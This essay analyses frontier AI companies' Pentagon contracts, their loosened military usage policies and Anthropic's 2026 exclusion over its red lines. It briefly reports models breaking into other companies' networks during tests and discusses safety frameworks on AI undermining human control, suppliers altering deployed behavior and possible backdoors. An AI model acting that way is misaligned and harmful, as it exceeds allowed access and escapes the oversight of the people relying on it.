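# Frontier AI companies as defense contractors: what military work and war do to their stance on AI safety

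## How the US military buys AI, and two predictions about what that does to safety

Frontier AI companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until 2024, and Google banned weapons and surveillance work until 2025, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). In July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI took contracts with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025). By early 2026, the US military was using commercial AI models in a war with Iran.

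These companies also employ safety staff, who test models for dangerous behavior, build safeguards, or set the rules for release and use. The companies take positions, in public and through lobbyists, on laws that would make some of that work compulsory. There are two opposing predictions about how defense business affects this safety work and lobbying. The muting prediction is that it makes companies support safety regulation less, or say less about it. The leverage prediction is that it strengthens safety staff, because military buyers demand tested and reliable systems. Both are plausible, and both depend on the details of Pentagon purchasing.

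### How a model reaches the military

The Pentagon ordinarily buys through procurement contracts, which involve a published solicitation, a competition and rules about pricing. The frontier companies' 2025 deals were instead prototype agreements, which the law classes as a kind of "other transaction". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that such agreements are legally binding but exempt from many purchasing rules. The Pentagon can accept a white paper or an oral presentation in place of a formal bid, and it has wide freedom to negotiate the terms. Its leadership must inform Congress and state in writing that a prototype project is essential to national security only if the project exceeds $500 million. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can move to production without a new competition. DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for military buyers, mentions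 this possibility when it advises them to hold a competition for the first award.

Congress created this authority in 1989 to attract universities and other outsiders. Spending through it rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to Government Accountability Office figures cited in *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made it one of two default routes for buying software. AI companies like it too. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms and found that they regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. They wanted quick, flexible, negotiable deals. The drawback for safety is that a contract with few standard terms includes a safeguard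 only if someone negotiates for it.

The military can also get a model through another company's product. Claude, Anthropic's model, reached classified military networks through Palantir, a data analytics company whose Maven Smart System helps commanders sort intelligence and choose targets. Amazon's cloud service hosts the versions of Claude that Anthropic built for national security agencies. In these arrangements, officers use the developer's model through one other company, and sometimes two.

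The network a model runs on matters as much as the company that sold it. The Pentagon sorts its cloud systems by "Impact Level". According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified information, level 6 is for classified data, and level 7 is for top secret and the most sensitive material. GenAI.mil, the chatbot portal that the Pentagon opened to its whole workforce in December 2025, runs at level 5. Drafting a memo on it is very different from using a model to pick a target. At first, Claude was the only model from the four 2025 contractors in classified use. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), to put their technology on levels 6 and 7.

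The announced values of these deals are a poor guide to how much money the companies receive. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced a ceiling of $200 million for each of the July 2025 awards, but a ceiling is an upper limit and doesn't commit the Pentagon to spending anything. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a database entry for OpenAI's award, lists about $2 million as legally committed at signing and the same total at the end of March 2026, which is one percent of the ceiling. OpenAI's military income may be higher, since Pentagon intelligence bodies can keep AI spending secret and money that passes through a reseller would not appear under the developer's name. Some deals plainly aren't meant to bring in income now. In August 2025 the federal government's central purchasing agency, GSA (2025), announced that Anthropic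 would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1.

### Who sets the limits once a model is in use

Each of these companies has a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with its models, and the company can rewrite it. A red line is narrower and meant to be firmer. It is a use that the company says it will not permit for any customer. OpenAI, for example, says its Pentagon agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But a policy or red line legally binds a customer like the Pentagon only as far as the contract adopts it.

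The Pentagon prefers contracts with an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, regardless of the supplier's usage policy. Anthropic would not accept the clause without exceptions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon moved to exclude the company. A respectable argument for the clause is that governments, unlike software vendors, answer for what their armies do. Even Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and a sharp critic of these deals, calls it worrying that private companies get to make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations".

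What the clause permits depends on the law, which restricts little in this area. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed to two gaps. The military regularly buys commercial datasets that include Americans' personal information, and no law prohibits it from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main restraint on such weapons is a Pentagon directive requiring designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon wrote the directive and can amend it, or skip the required senior review in cases of "urgent military need", which Toh and Ayoub point out is undefined. A company that signs the clause is therefore relying largely on the Pentagon to restrain itself.

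That leaves the safety stack, meaning the technical safeguards around a model, such as training that makes it refuse certain requests and classifiers that detect forbidden uses. Control of the stack matters because a refusal takes effect whether or not anyone has read the contract. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), a conceptual paper written from the state's point of view, lists the ways a supplier keeps some control over a deployed model. The supplier can build restrictions into the model's behavior, change that behavior in an update, or suspend access, and it may be the only party that can explain why the model refused something. Wei and Shu propose that the state own the surrounding system, with the right to freeze or roll back a version, keep its own logs, and swap one supplier's model for another's.

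The Pentagon has sought leverage over its AI suppliers in at least two ways. One is to seek models that rarely refuse requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) revealed that contract papers, which the government released under a freedom-of-information lawsuit, describe "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected this wording and that the final contract does not contain it, which still implies that the Pentagon asked for it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed version, then retracted the confirmation. The other way is to replace suppliers. The faster the Pentagon can do this, the less leverage a supplier has when it threatens to withdraw. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of Pentagon research and technology, told Vincent (*DOD poised to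 move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026) and other reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had already moved to other models.

### The muting prediction

The muting prediction starts with revenue, and depends more on what the Pentagon might pay than on what it has paid. A $2 million prototype can lead to a production contract without a new competition, and the department's budget is about $1 trillion a year. A company that hopes for such a contract has a reason not to annoy the officials who would award it.

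It also has reason to fear exclusion, which can mean losing far more than one contract. Anthropic received a supply chain risk designation, a legal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, which bars the product from those systems. The Pentagon's eight agreements of May 2026 add to the pressure because they make each supplier easier to replace. Michael defended them as ordinary prudence, reasonably arguing that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". But Warren cites press reports that officials also hoped the deals would push Anthropic to give up its reservations.

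AI companies also want favorable government decisions that matter more to them than any defense contract. President Trump has repealed an order that required AI companies to disclose safety test results, tried to block states from regulating AI, and relaxed export controls on advanced chips. A company that campaigns for a state safety law is therefore opposing the president, who commands the military and also makes those other decisions. On this view, war makes the pressure worse, because criticism that seems principled in peacetime can look disloyal once soldiers are fighting, so executives who might have spoken up keep quiet.

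Strong evidence for muting would be a company that backed a safety law before it had a defense contract and opposed or ignored a comparable bill afterwards, while companies without such contracts kept their positions. Internal messages in which staff cited the Pentagon as the reason would be stronger still. Evidence against muting would be a contractor that kept supporting binding rules even when this hurt its standing with the administration, especially during a war.

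Opposition to regulation is weak evidence by itself for the muting prediction, because AI companies have ordinary commercial reasons to oppose it. In August 2025, a month after the Pentagon awards, a group including the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's cofounder Greg Brockman created a political fund to oppose candidates who wanted to slow AI down. The timing fits the prediction, but Toh and Ayoub trace the model for the fund to the cryptocurrency industry, which was not protecting a place in the defense budget. Silence is even harder to interpret, because a company that says nothing about a bill rarely explains why.

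### The leverage prediction

The case for leverage starts with the military having better reason than most customers to want software that works, because a model that misreads an image can get soldiers or civilians killed. The military has also had expensive lessons, including an augmented-reality headset from Microsoft on which the Army spent around $1.5 billion. A majority of soldiers who used it reported at least one physical impairment, and auditors found that officials had not defined basic measures for testing whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing it in battle.

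A buyer that has learned from this writes tests into its contracts. The supplier then needs people to run the tests and to explain and fix any failures, which at a frontier AI company is work for safety staff. If the company cannot win or keep the contract without them, executives have to listen to them. The Pentagon could go further and turn a good test into a procurement standard, which every product must meet before the government may buy or use it. The standard would also apply to companies whose safety staff had no such influence.

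Some early signs fit the leverage prediction. When Anthropic announced its 2025 award, it cited "rigorous safety testing" and "strict usage policies" as reasons why Claude suited national security work. All four of the 2025 contracts tasked the companies with forecasting risks from coming models. OpenAI's February 2026 amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", and The Intercept found nothing equivalent in the released Google and xAI papers. The government blacked out the whole section, so outsiders can see little beyond the heading. OpenAI has also defended its deal by claiming stronger safeguards than Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. The leverage prediction implies that suppliers will compete over safeguards in this way, though such claims are easy to make.

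Two things could break the chain. One is that the military may not insist on tests. Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees testing of major weapons, and a new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not fixed by statute if it slows the delivery of AI, as GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes. In a 2022 review, one of the Pentagon's own units concluded that the department lacked the people and tools to check suppliers' compliance with its AI principles and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". That dependence makes a company's safety staff the only people who know what is wrong with a model, but gives no one a reason to ask them.

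Safety staff and military buyers can mean different things by "reliable." Both want a model that makes few errors, but safety staff also want it to decline some requests, which a military buyer may regard as a defect, as the draft wording on refusals suggests. Demand for accuracy could bring a safety team more money and computers while the same contract removes the safeguards the team cares about most. Whether those resources give the team leverage depends on what it can stop.

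So headcount and job titles are weak evidence. A contract term that lets safety staff delay or block a deployment would be strong evidence for the leverage prediction, and a case in which they used it and the company kept the work would be stronger. A required test that a model failed would also count, if the supplier then had to fix the model. Evidence against the prediction would include waived tests, contracts that leave every judgment about use to the government, and a supplier that lost business after insisting on its safeguards. Both predictions can also come true in one company, if it has more engineers testing military models and fewer lobbyists supporting safety bills.

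### Iran and China

The only wartime evidence comes from the Iran war. Toh and Ayoub report that the military used Claude to analyze intelligence and identify targets in the strikes of February 2026. In the same weeks, the Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic and signing with its rivals. What the companies said, signed and refused in those months is on record, except for the parts that remain classified or redacted.

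Any claim about how AI companies would behave in a large war between the United States and China is a forecast, but the prospect of one already influences the debate. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has blamed excessive regulation and bureaucracy for the West's failure to deter China. An actual war would probably bring bigger orders, more secrecy and much stronger pressure to conform, all of which favor muting. It would also increase the damage a faulty model could do, which favors leverage. The Iran war can show whether these forces exist, but not how strong they would become in a long war against an opponent with advanced AI of its own.

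## How four AI companies opened their models to the military, 2024 to 2025

At the start of 2024, the frontier AI companies' own rules kept them out of most military work. OpenAI banned it, Meta banned it in the terms for its Llama models, Google had promised not to build weapons, and Anthropic had a general usage policy with no published exceptions for governments. Thirteen months later, all four had loosened these rules, and none had yet signed one of the $200 million Pentagon agreements. This order matters for the muting prediction because the companies could not have loosened their rules to protect agreements they did not yet have, though they could have done so in the hope of getting them.

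### OpenAI

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm", with examples including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". In the rewritten policy, OpenAI told users not to harm themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the removal. The Intercept reported it two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

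An OpenAI spokesperson, Niko Felix, first explained that the company wanted broad principles that users could easily remember. Felix later added that it also wanted to pursue some national security projects, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a longer statement quoted by Army Technology, a spokesperson said OpenAI was already working with DARPA to secure open-source software, and that it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses permitted this. That was a sensible reason to narrow the ban but not to drop it, because OpenAI could have exempted defensive cybersecurity.

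Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that OpenAI had moved from a rule about safety to one about "flexibility and compliance with the law", and much warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, a professor emerita at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s, predicted that OpenAI would use the new wording to support military operations. "Weapons" is a narrower term than "warfare", so the company could do this as long as its models were not directly involved in developing a weapon.

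OpenAI did something close to that eleven months later, on December 4, 2024, when it announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones and military software. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), the two companies intended to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats, so that the combined system could "detect, assess and respond to" attacks in real time. The press release, which ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024) reproduces, presents the work as protecting American and allied personnel. Stopping an incoming drone is among the most defensible uses of military force. Still, a model that helps decide how to respond to an attack is hard to separate from the weapon that responds, and OpenAI's 2023 policy would have prohibited the work.

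Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* reports that OpenAI also hired a former Pentagon official to lead its national security policy team and put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, on its board. In April 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at Vanderbilt University that OpenAI was "proud to" work on national security, according to Newsio's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract* (2025).

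### Anthropic

Anthropic kept its general rules and wrote exceptions to them. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June 6, 2024, applied to everyone who used its products. On June 26, in *Expanding access to Claude for government*, the company announced contract terms that let a few selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to expose a sabotage campaign or warn of another country's military preparations. Anthropic said that such uses were beneficial and that early warning could give diplomats time to prevent an attack. It kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious hacking, and the design or use of weapons. It also limited the exceptions to models at "AI Safety Level 2", a tier in the company's scheme for matching safeguards to a model's dangers.

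Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists what the company considers before it makes an exception: whether the model suits the task, what the law allows the agency to do, whether the agency will keep talking to Anthropic, what safeguards exist, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under. Anthropic therefore has to judge each government customer and can refuse. An all-lawful-uses clause removes that power, so the 2024 policy already contained the basis for the later dispute with the Pentagon.

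The limits of the exceptions were unclear, because armies also use intelligence analysis to find targets. A company that permits the analysis but forbids the "use of weapons" has to decide where one becomes the other, and it may not be present when that happens. Nuclear research raises a similar difficulty. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would offer Claude to more than 10,000 staff, and listed nuclear deterrence among the fields that would benefit.

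In November 2024 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to American defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* explains that working through government contractors was attractive because they could handle the security and purchasing requirements. For a young company this was much quicker than getting its own clearances. It also put Claude on classified networks well before rival products, so the company with the most detailed restrictions became the military's first supplier there.

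### Meta

On November 4, 2024, the day before the presidential election, Meta opened Llama, a family of models that people can download and run on their own machines, to US agencies working on defense and national security and to their contractors. Mobile World Live noted at the time that Meta's terms prohibited military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses. Meta announced no change to those terms for other users.

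Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, made the announcement in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. The partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Booz Allen. Some uses he described were mundane, such as Oracle's tool for summarizing aircraft maintenance documents. Others were closer to combat. The data company Scale AI, for example, was adapting Llama for missions such as planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities.

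Clegg's main argument was about China. He wrote that a worldwide standard for open models would emerge whether or not the United States took part, and that democracies would be better off if it was American. However, *Meta is making Llama accessible to U.S. agencies and contractors* (Bhaskar, 2024) mentions that Reuters had just reported that China had built a model for potential military use on top of an older version of Llama. Meta's ban had not prevented this, and probably could not have, because a company cannot recall a model that somebody has already downloaded.

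The same is true when the user is the Pentagon. Clegg said the countries that deploy AI are responsible for using it ethically and lawfully, which is roughly the Pentagon's own position on who should set limits. Meta had little choice about that, because a contractor running Llama on its own servers can retrain it, and Meta cannot monitor its use or cut off access. Meta's safety staff can work on a model before its release but can do little afterwards, so the leverage prediction barely applies here.

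Meta's move may also have had a domestic purpose. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, read it as part of the argument over whether companies should release powerful models openly. That is plausible, because a government whose contractors depend on Llama has a reason not to restrict models like it. If so, defense work gives the company a patriotic argument against safety rules instead of making it go quiet about them, an effect that neither prediction quite covers.

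Meta's most direct military business is in hardware. In May 2025, Meta and Anduril announced that they would build mixed-reality headsets for soldiers. Anduril had already taken over the Army's headset program from Microsoft, whose version had made many soldiers unwell. In September 2025, the Army awarded Anduril $159 million to prototype a successor, with Meta among its partners. A headset contract gives the buyer many reasons to test for comfort and reliability, but few to consult Meta's AI safety staff.

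Meta has had only a small part in the Pentagon's main programs as a supplier of AI models. It was not among the companies that received the July 2025 agreements, or among the seven that DW named in its report on the classified-network deals of May 2026. Those seven include Reflection, a startup that makes open-source models, so the Pentagon evidently does not object to open models as such. Agencies and contractors can run Llama without such an agreement, so Meta's absence is little indication of how much they use it. Its absence does mean that Meta has had no occasion to negotiate limits in these deals.

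### Google

Google's rule was the oldest and most public. In 2018, staff protests led Google to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage. Google then published a list of "AI applications we will not pursue", which covered weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and technologies that were likely to cause overall harm or whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. In the same document, Google promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. By 2021 it was seeking the Pentagon's business again, according to a Wired article cited in the *Letter to Google on AI principles revisions* from Senator Markey's office.

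On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list. The new principles call for "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). In Google's blog post *Responsible AI*, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, cite "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argue that democracies should lead it. They do not mention the abandoned promises. When the news agency AFP asked about the promises, a spokesperson referred it to the same post, according to Fortune (2025).

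Google now promises to assess whether the benefits of a project "substantially outweigh" its risks. In 2018 it made much the same promise about its AI projects, but it also ruled out weapons regardless of the balance. An engineer who objected to a weapons project could cite that ban and ask why the company was ignoring it. Now the engineer has to persuade whoever weighs the benefits and risks, and that person may also be responsible for sales.

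In the same blog post, Google announced a stronger Frontier Safety Framework, its procedure for handling severe risks from its most capable models. The new version covered the theft of models, misuse of dangerous capabilities, and the possibility that an AI system might deliberately undermine human control. Google was expanding its safety staff's work on the models' dangers while removing a limit on what customers could do with them. Someone who looked only at safety budgets or documents would have seen an improvement in February 2025 and missed the removal of that limit.

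### The agreements of June and July 2025

On June 13, 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives into its Reserve as lieutenant colonels, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief; Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief; Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research; and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. The Army wanted part-time advice on adopting technology, and the executives kept their civilian jobs. None of them held a safety post. The commissions gave senior people at two frontier companies a personal tie to the institution their employers were selling to. One would look for this kind of tie when testing the muting prediction, but it is not evidence that anyone kept quiet.

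OpenAI's Pentagon agreement followed three days later. OpenAI (2025) described it as a pilot program to improve "administrative operations", such as health care for service members and their families, the handling of purchasing data, and cyber defense. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), published the same day, describes prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". Both descriptions may be accurate, since the agreement was broad, but OpenAI did not disclose in its post that the agreement extended to warfighting. It did say that every use had to comply with its usage policies.

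An official told DefenseScoop the next day that more such deals were coming, and on July 14 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI. It treated these and OpenAI's as parts of one program. The four agreements have consecutive reference numbers and nearly identical official descriptions of the work. The Department of Defense committed $1,999,998 to Google at signing, the same amount it had committed to OpenAI. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* lists the same sum for Anthropic. CDAO announced that the purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the department did not specify the missions.

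The choice of xAI is a small test of the leverage prediction. An update to Grok, xAI's chatbot, had recently caused it to produce a stream of antisemitic comments and call itself "MechaHitler". Anthropic was presenting its safety testing as a reason to buy Claude, but the Pentagon gave both companies the same award ceiling. Officials may well have chosen their suppliers before the Grok episode, and they could have intended to use the prototype trial to find such problems before relying on the model. Still, the size of the awards is no evidence that the Pentagon considered a supplier's safety record important.

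### What the agreements gave safety staff

The fullest evidence about the terms comes from more than 400 heavily redacted pages that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The pages show that the Pentagon was buying expertise as well as software. Under a provision in all four agreements, the companies may receive military test datasets, briefings on operations and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on the Pentagon's strategy for using it.

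Google's agreement commits it to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI", brief officials on how adversaries use AI, and lead seminars on responsible AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were also to join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. The companies therefore advise the Defense Department on how to use their products and, by implication, how much to buy. This is fairly common in defense contracting, and a company could use the role to argue for better testing as easily as for bigger orders.

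Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge who studies machine learning and war, told The Intercept that the terms have engineers "working in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Her description goes somewhat beyond the quoted contract text, which lists "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems" as areas in which the parties would refine the models. Autonomous systems can include weapons, but also supply drones and programs that patch software. Goodfriend has better support for her observation that Anthropic and OpenAI declared red lines on autonomous weapons well after they had agreed to work on some kind of autonomous system.

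Risk forecasting is the task closest to what safety staff ordinarily do. The contracts describe the companies as having "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and call for them to help the Pentagon understand the risks of forthcoming models, so that it can "avoid strategic surprise". Staff who already test unreleased models for dangerous behavior are best placed to do this. The agreements could also help them in their own work, because the Pentagon has realistic intelligence reports, and a team can hardly measure how often a model misreads such reports without some to test it on.

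Safety staff stood to gain an audience, useful data, and a new argument for their budgets, but the released text gives them no new power. It doesn't let them delay a deployment, require the Pentagon to act on a forecast, or require the supplier to fix the problems a forecast identifies. The redacted sections, which include descriptions of work that the Pentagon added later, could contain such terms. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have both been keen to publicize their safeguards, and they would probably have publicized a right to stop a deployment.

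Forecasting can also draw safety staff away from their employer's own products. Anthropic described its part of the work as anticipating and countering "potential adversarial uses of AI". Studying what a hostile state might do with AI is valuable, but staff who spend a year on it have less time to test whether Claude is reliable enough for an American command post.

Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to companies reporting the risks of their own products because they have a conflict of interest. Khlaaf argues that the public should have independent assessments, since it will live with the consequences. Khlaaf also says that the companies' forecasts have offered little evidence and have favored risks that flatter the companies, such as an arms race or human extinction. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks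 during tests, which made Khlaaf doubt their fitness to design safeguards for others.

The conflict of interest is real, but the break-ins also show why the Pentagon would want to ask the companies. They happened during the companies' own testing, and the public learned of them because the companies disclosed them. An outside assessor can examine an unreleased model only if its developer cooperates. Many safety researchers with nothing to sell also take extinction seriously, so it is not merely a marketing theme. A reasonable buyer would treat a supplier's forecast as a disclosure and then have somebody else check it. Nothing in the released text provides for such a check, and the Pentagon had already admitted in 2022 that it depended on vendors to monitor themselves. Khlaaf's objection is therefore strongest as a criticism of the Pentagon for requesting forecasts without arranging an independent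 check.

### Why the companies changed their rules

OpenAI and Anthropic changed course in the first half of 2024, under President Biden, and Meta did so before the result of that year's presidential election was known. Only Google acted after President Trump took office, two weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended the inauguration, and it had already been rebuilding its Pentagon business for years. These dates rule out a wish to please Trump as the explanation for the companies' shift.

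The Biden Pentagon also wanted AI. In November 2023 its deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, called AI a key part of the department's approach to innovation, but warned that most commercial offerings were not yet "technically mature enough" to meet its ethical principles. Political loyalty did not decide the 2025 awards. In June, during a public feud with Elon Musk, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of all Musk's companies, as Fortune (2025) reported, but xAI still received its agreement the following month. The new administration may well explain why Google acted when it did, but not why all four companies opened their models to the military.

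As an explanation, rivalry with China fits Meta's and Google's statements better than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It is Clegg's central argument, and Google alludes to it in its post without naming China. OpenAI did not mention it in its statements of January 2024, nor did Anthropic in its statements that June. The rivalry was also years old by then, so it cannot by itself explain why the rules changed in 2024 rather than 2021. The companies' products, however, had changed. They had little in the way of chatbots to sell the military in 2021, but by 2024 military staff were already using OpenAI's models to speed up paperwork.

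Observers first pointed to revenue as the explanation. Within days of OpenAI's change, Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* noted the lucrative defense market it could open. The sequence at OpenAI and Anthropic fits this well: both loosened their rules, then set up government sales divisions (described in Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*), and then won direct awards. But OpenAI waited 17 months for its agreement, and an initial $2 million is trivial for a company of its size, so the motive must have been the money it expected later. Revenue explains Meta's decision least well, since Meta gives Llama away.

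Competition between the companies best explains how quickly they moved. Meta and Anthropic announced their arrangements in November 2024, OpenAI joined Anduril in early December, and Google dropped its pledge in early February. Once one capable model is available to the military, a rival that holds back loses business and protects nobody, because the military has the technology anyway. Competition cannot explain OpenAI's first step, because it had none of these rivals to follow. Suchman and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute pointed instead to Microsoft, a major defense contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its tools. The announcements may also have come close together because the models were all becoming useful to the military at about the same time.

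All of these explanations could hold even if the companies did not yet depend on the Pentagon. The rule changes are therefore weak evidence for the muting prediction, which is about what happens once a company has defense business to lose. They do show that the companies would rewrite their limits for a customer they hoped to win. By July 2025 the Pentagon had four suppliers on nearly identical terms, so if one insisted on a limit, the Pentagon could turn to the other three.

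## Anthropic's refusal, its exclusion by the Pentagon and the court cases

By January 2026 Anthropic had loosened its rules for military customers well beyond its 2024 exceptions, which had kept a ban on malicious hacking. Its policy for Pentagon users now allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out these details among the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon had not treated either prohibition as a danger. While both were in force, its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a top-secret clearance.

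### From negotiation to ban

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions, but not the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months from December 4. Lin describes the private talks as respectful throughout.

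On January 9, 2026, Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The instruction was in his AI strategy for the department, in a part subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Until then Anthropic had been negotiating its own terms, but now it needed an exemption from a policy that covered all its competitors, and they might have asked for exemptions too.

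The argument also became public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and in February he gave the *New York Times* an interview on the subject. Newspapers reported on the talks, citing unnamed sources. Hegseth said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

On February 24 Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. According to Heck's account, which the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that he had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the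 company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Lin later treated the two threats as contradictory, since a company can hardly be both a danger to national security and essential to it. They are less contradictory than they sound, because a military that depends on one supplier has the most to fear from that supplier's objections. But a government that really expected sabotage would be unlikely to force the company to keep working for it.

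On February 26, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted, saying Anthropic could not do so "in good conscience." He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, got six months to phase it out. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own classified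 agreement within hours, and the war with Iran began almost immediately afterwards.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts.

On March 2, Michael wrote the memorandum that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of March 4, he sent Amodei new draft language with the comment "I think we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government might well have made a quiet deal with Anthropic once it had punished the company in public. Perhaps Michael hoped to use the designation as a bargaining chip. Neither explanation suggests that he thought Anthropic would sabotage its models.

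### The Pentagon's case

Before an operation begins, a commander needs to know whether the equipment will work. If a supplier forbids certain uses, someone has to decide whether a given operation falls under the ban, and the supplier may read the contract differently from the military's lawyers. This is a good argument for the all-lawful-uses clause, even if everyone at Anthropic has good intentions.

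Michael gave two examples. At a meeting on December 4, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. An officer with minutes to act would not want to wait for a company in San Francisco to answer, though Anthropic may have thought of this as flexibility. His other example was that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found this example weak. The government never explained what the executive was worried about, Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

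Besides citing uncertainty about the contract, Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed a red line. He also argued that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" controlled by a hostile party, with possible hidden biases or backdoors.

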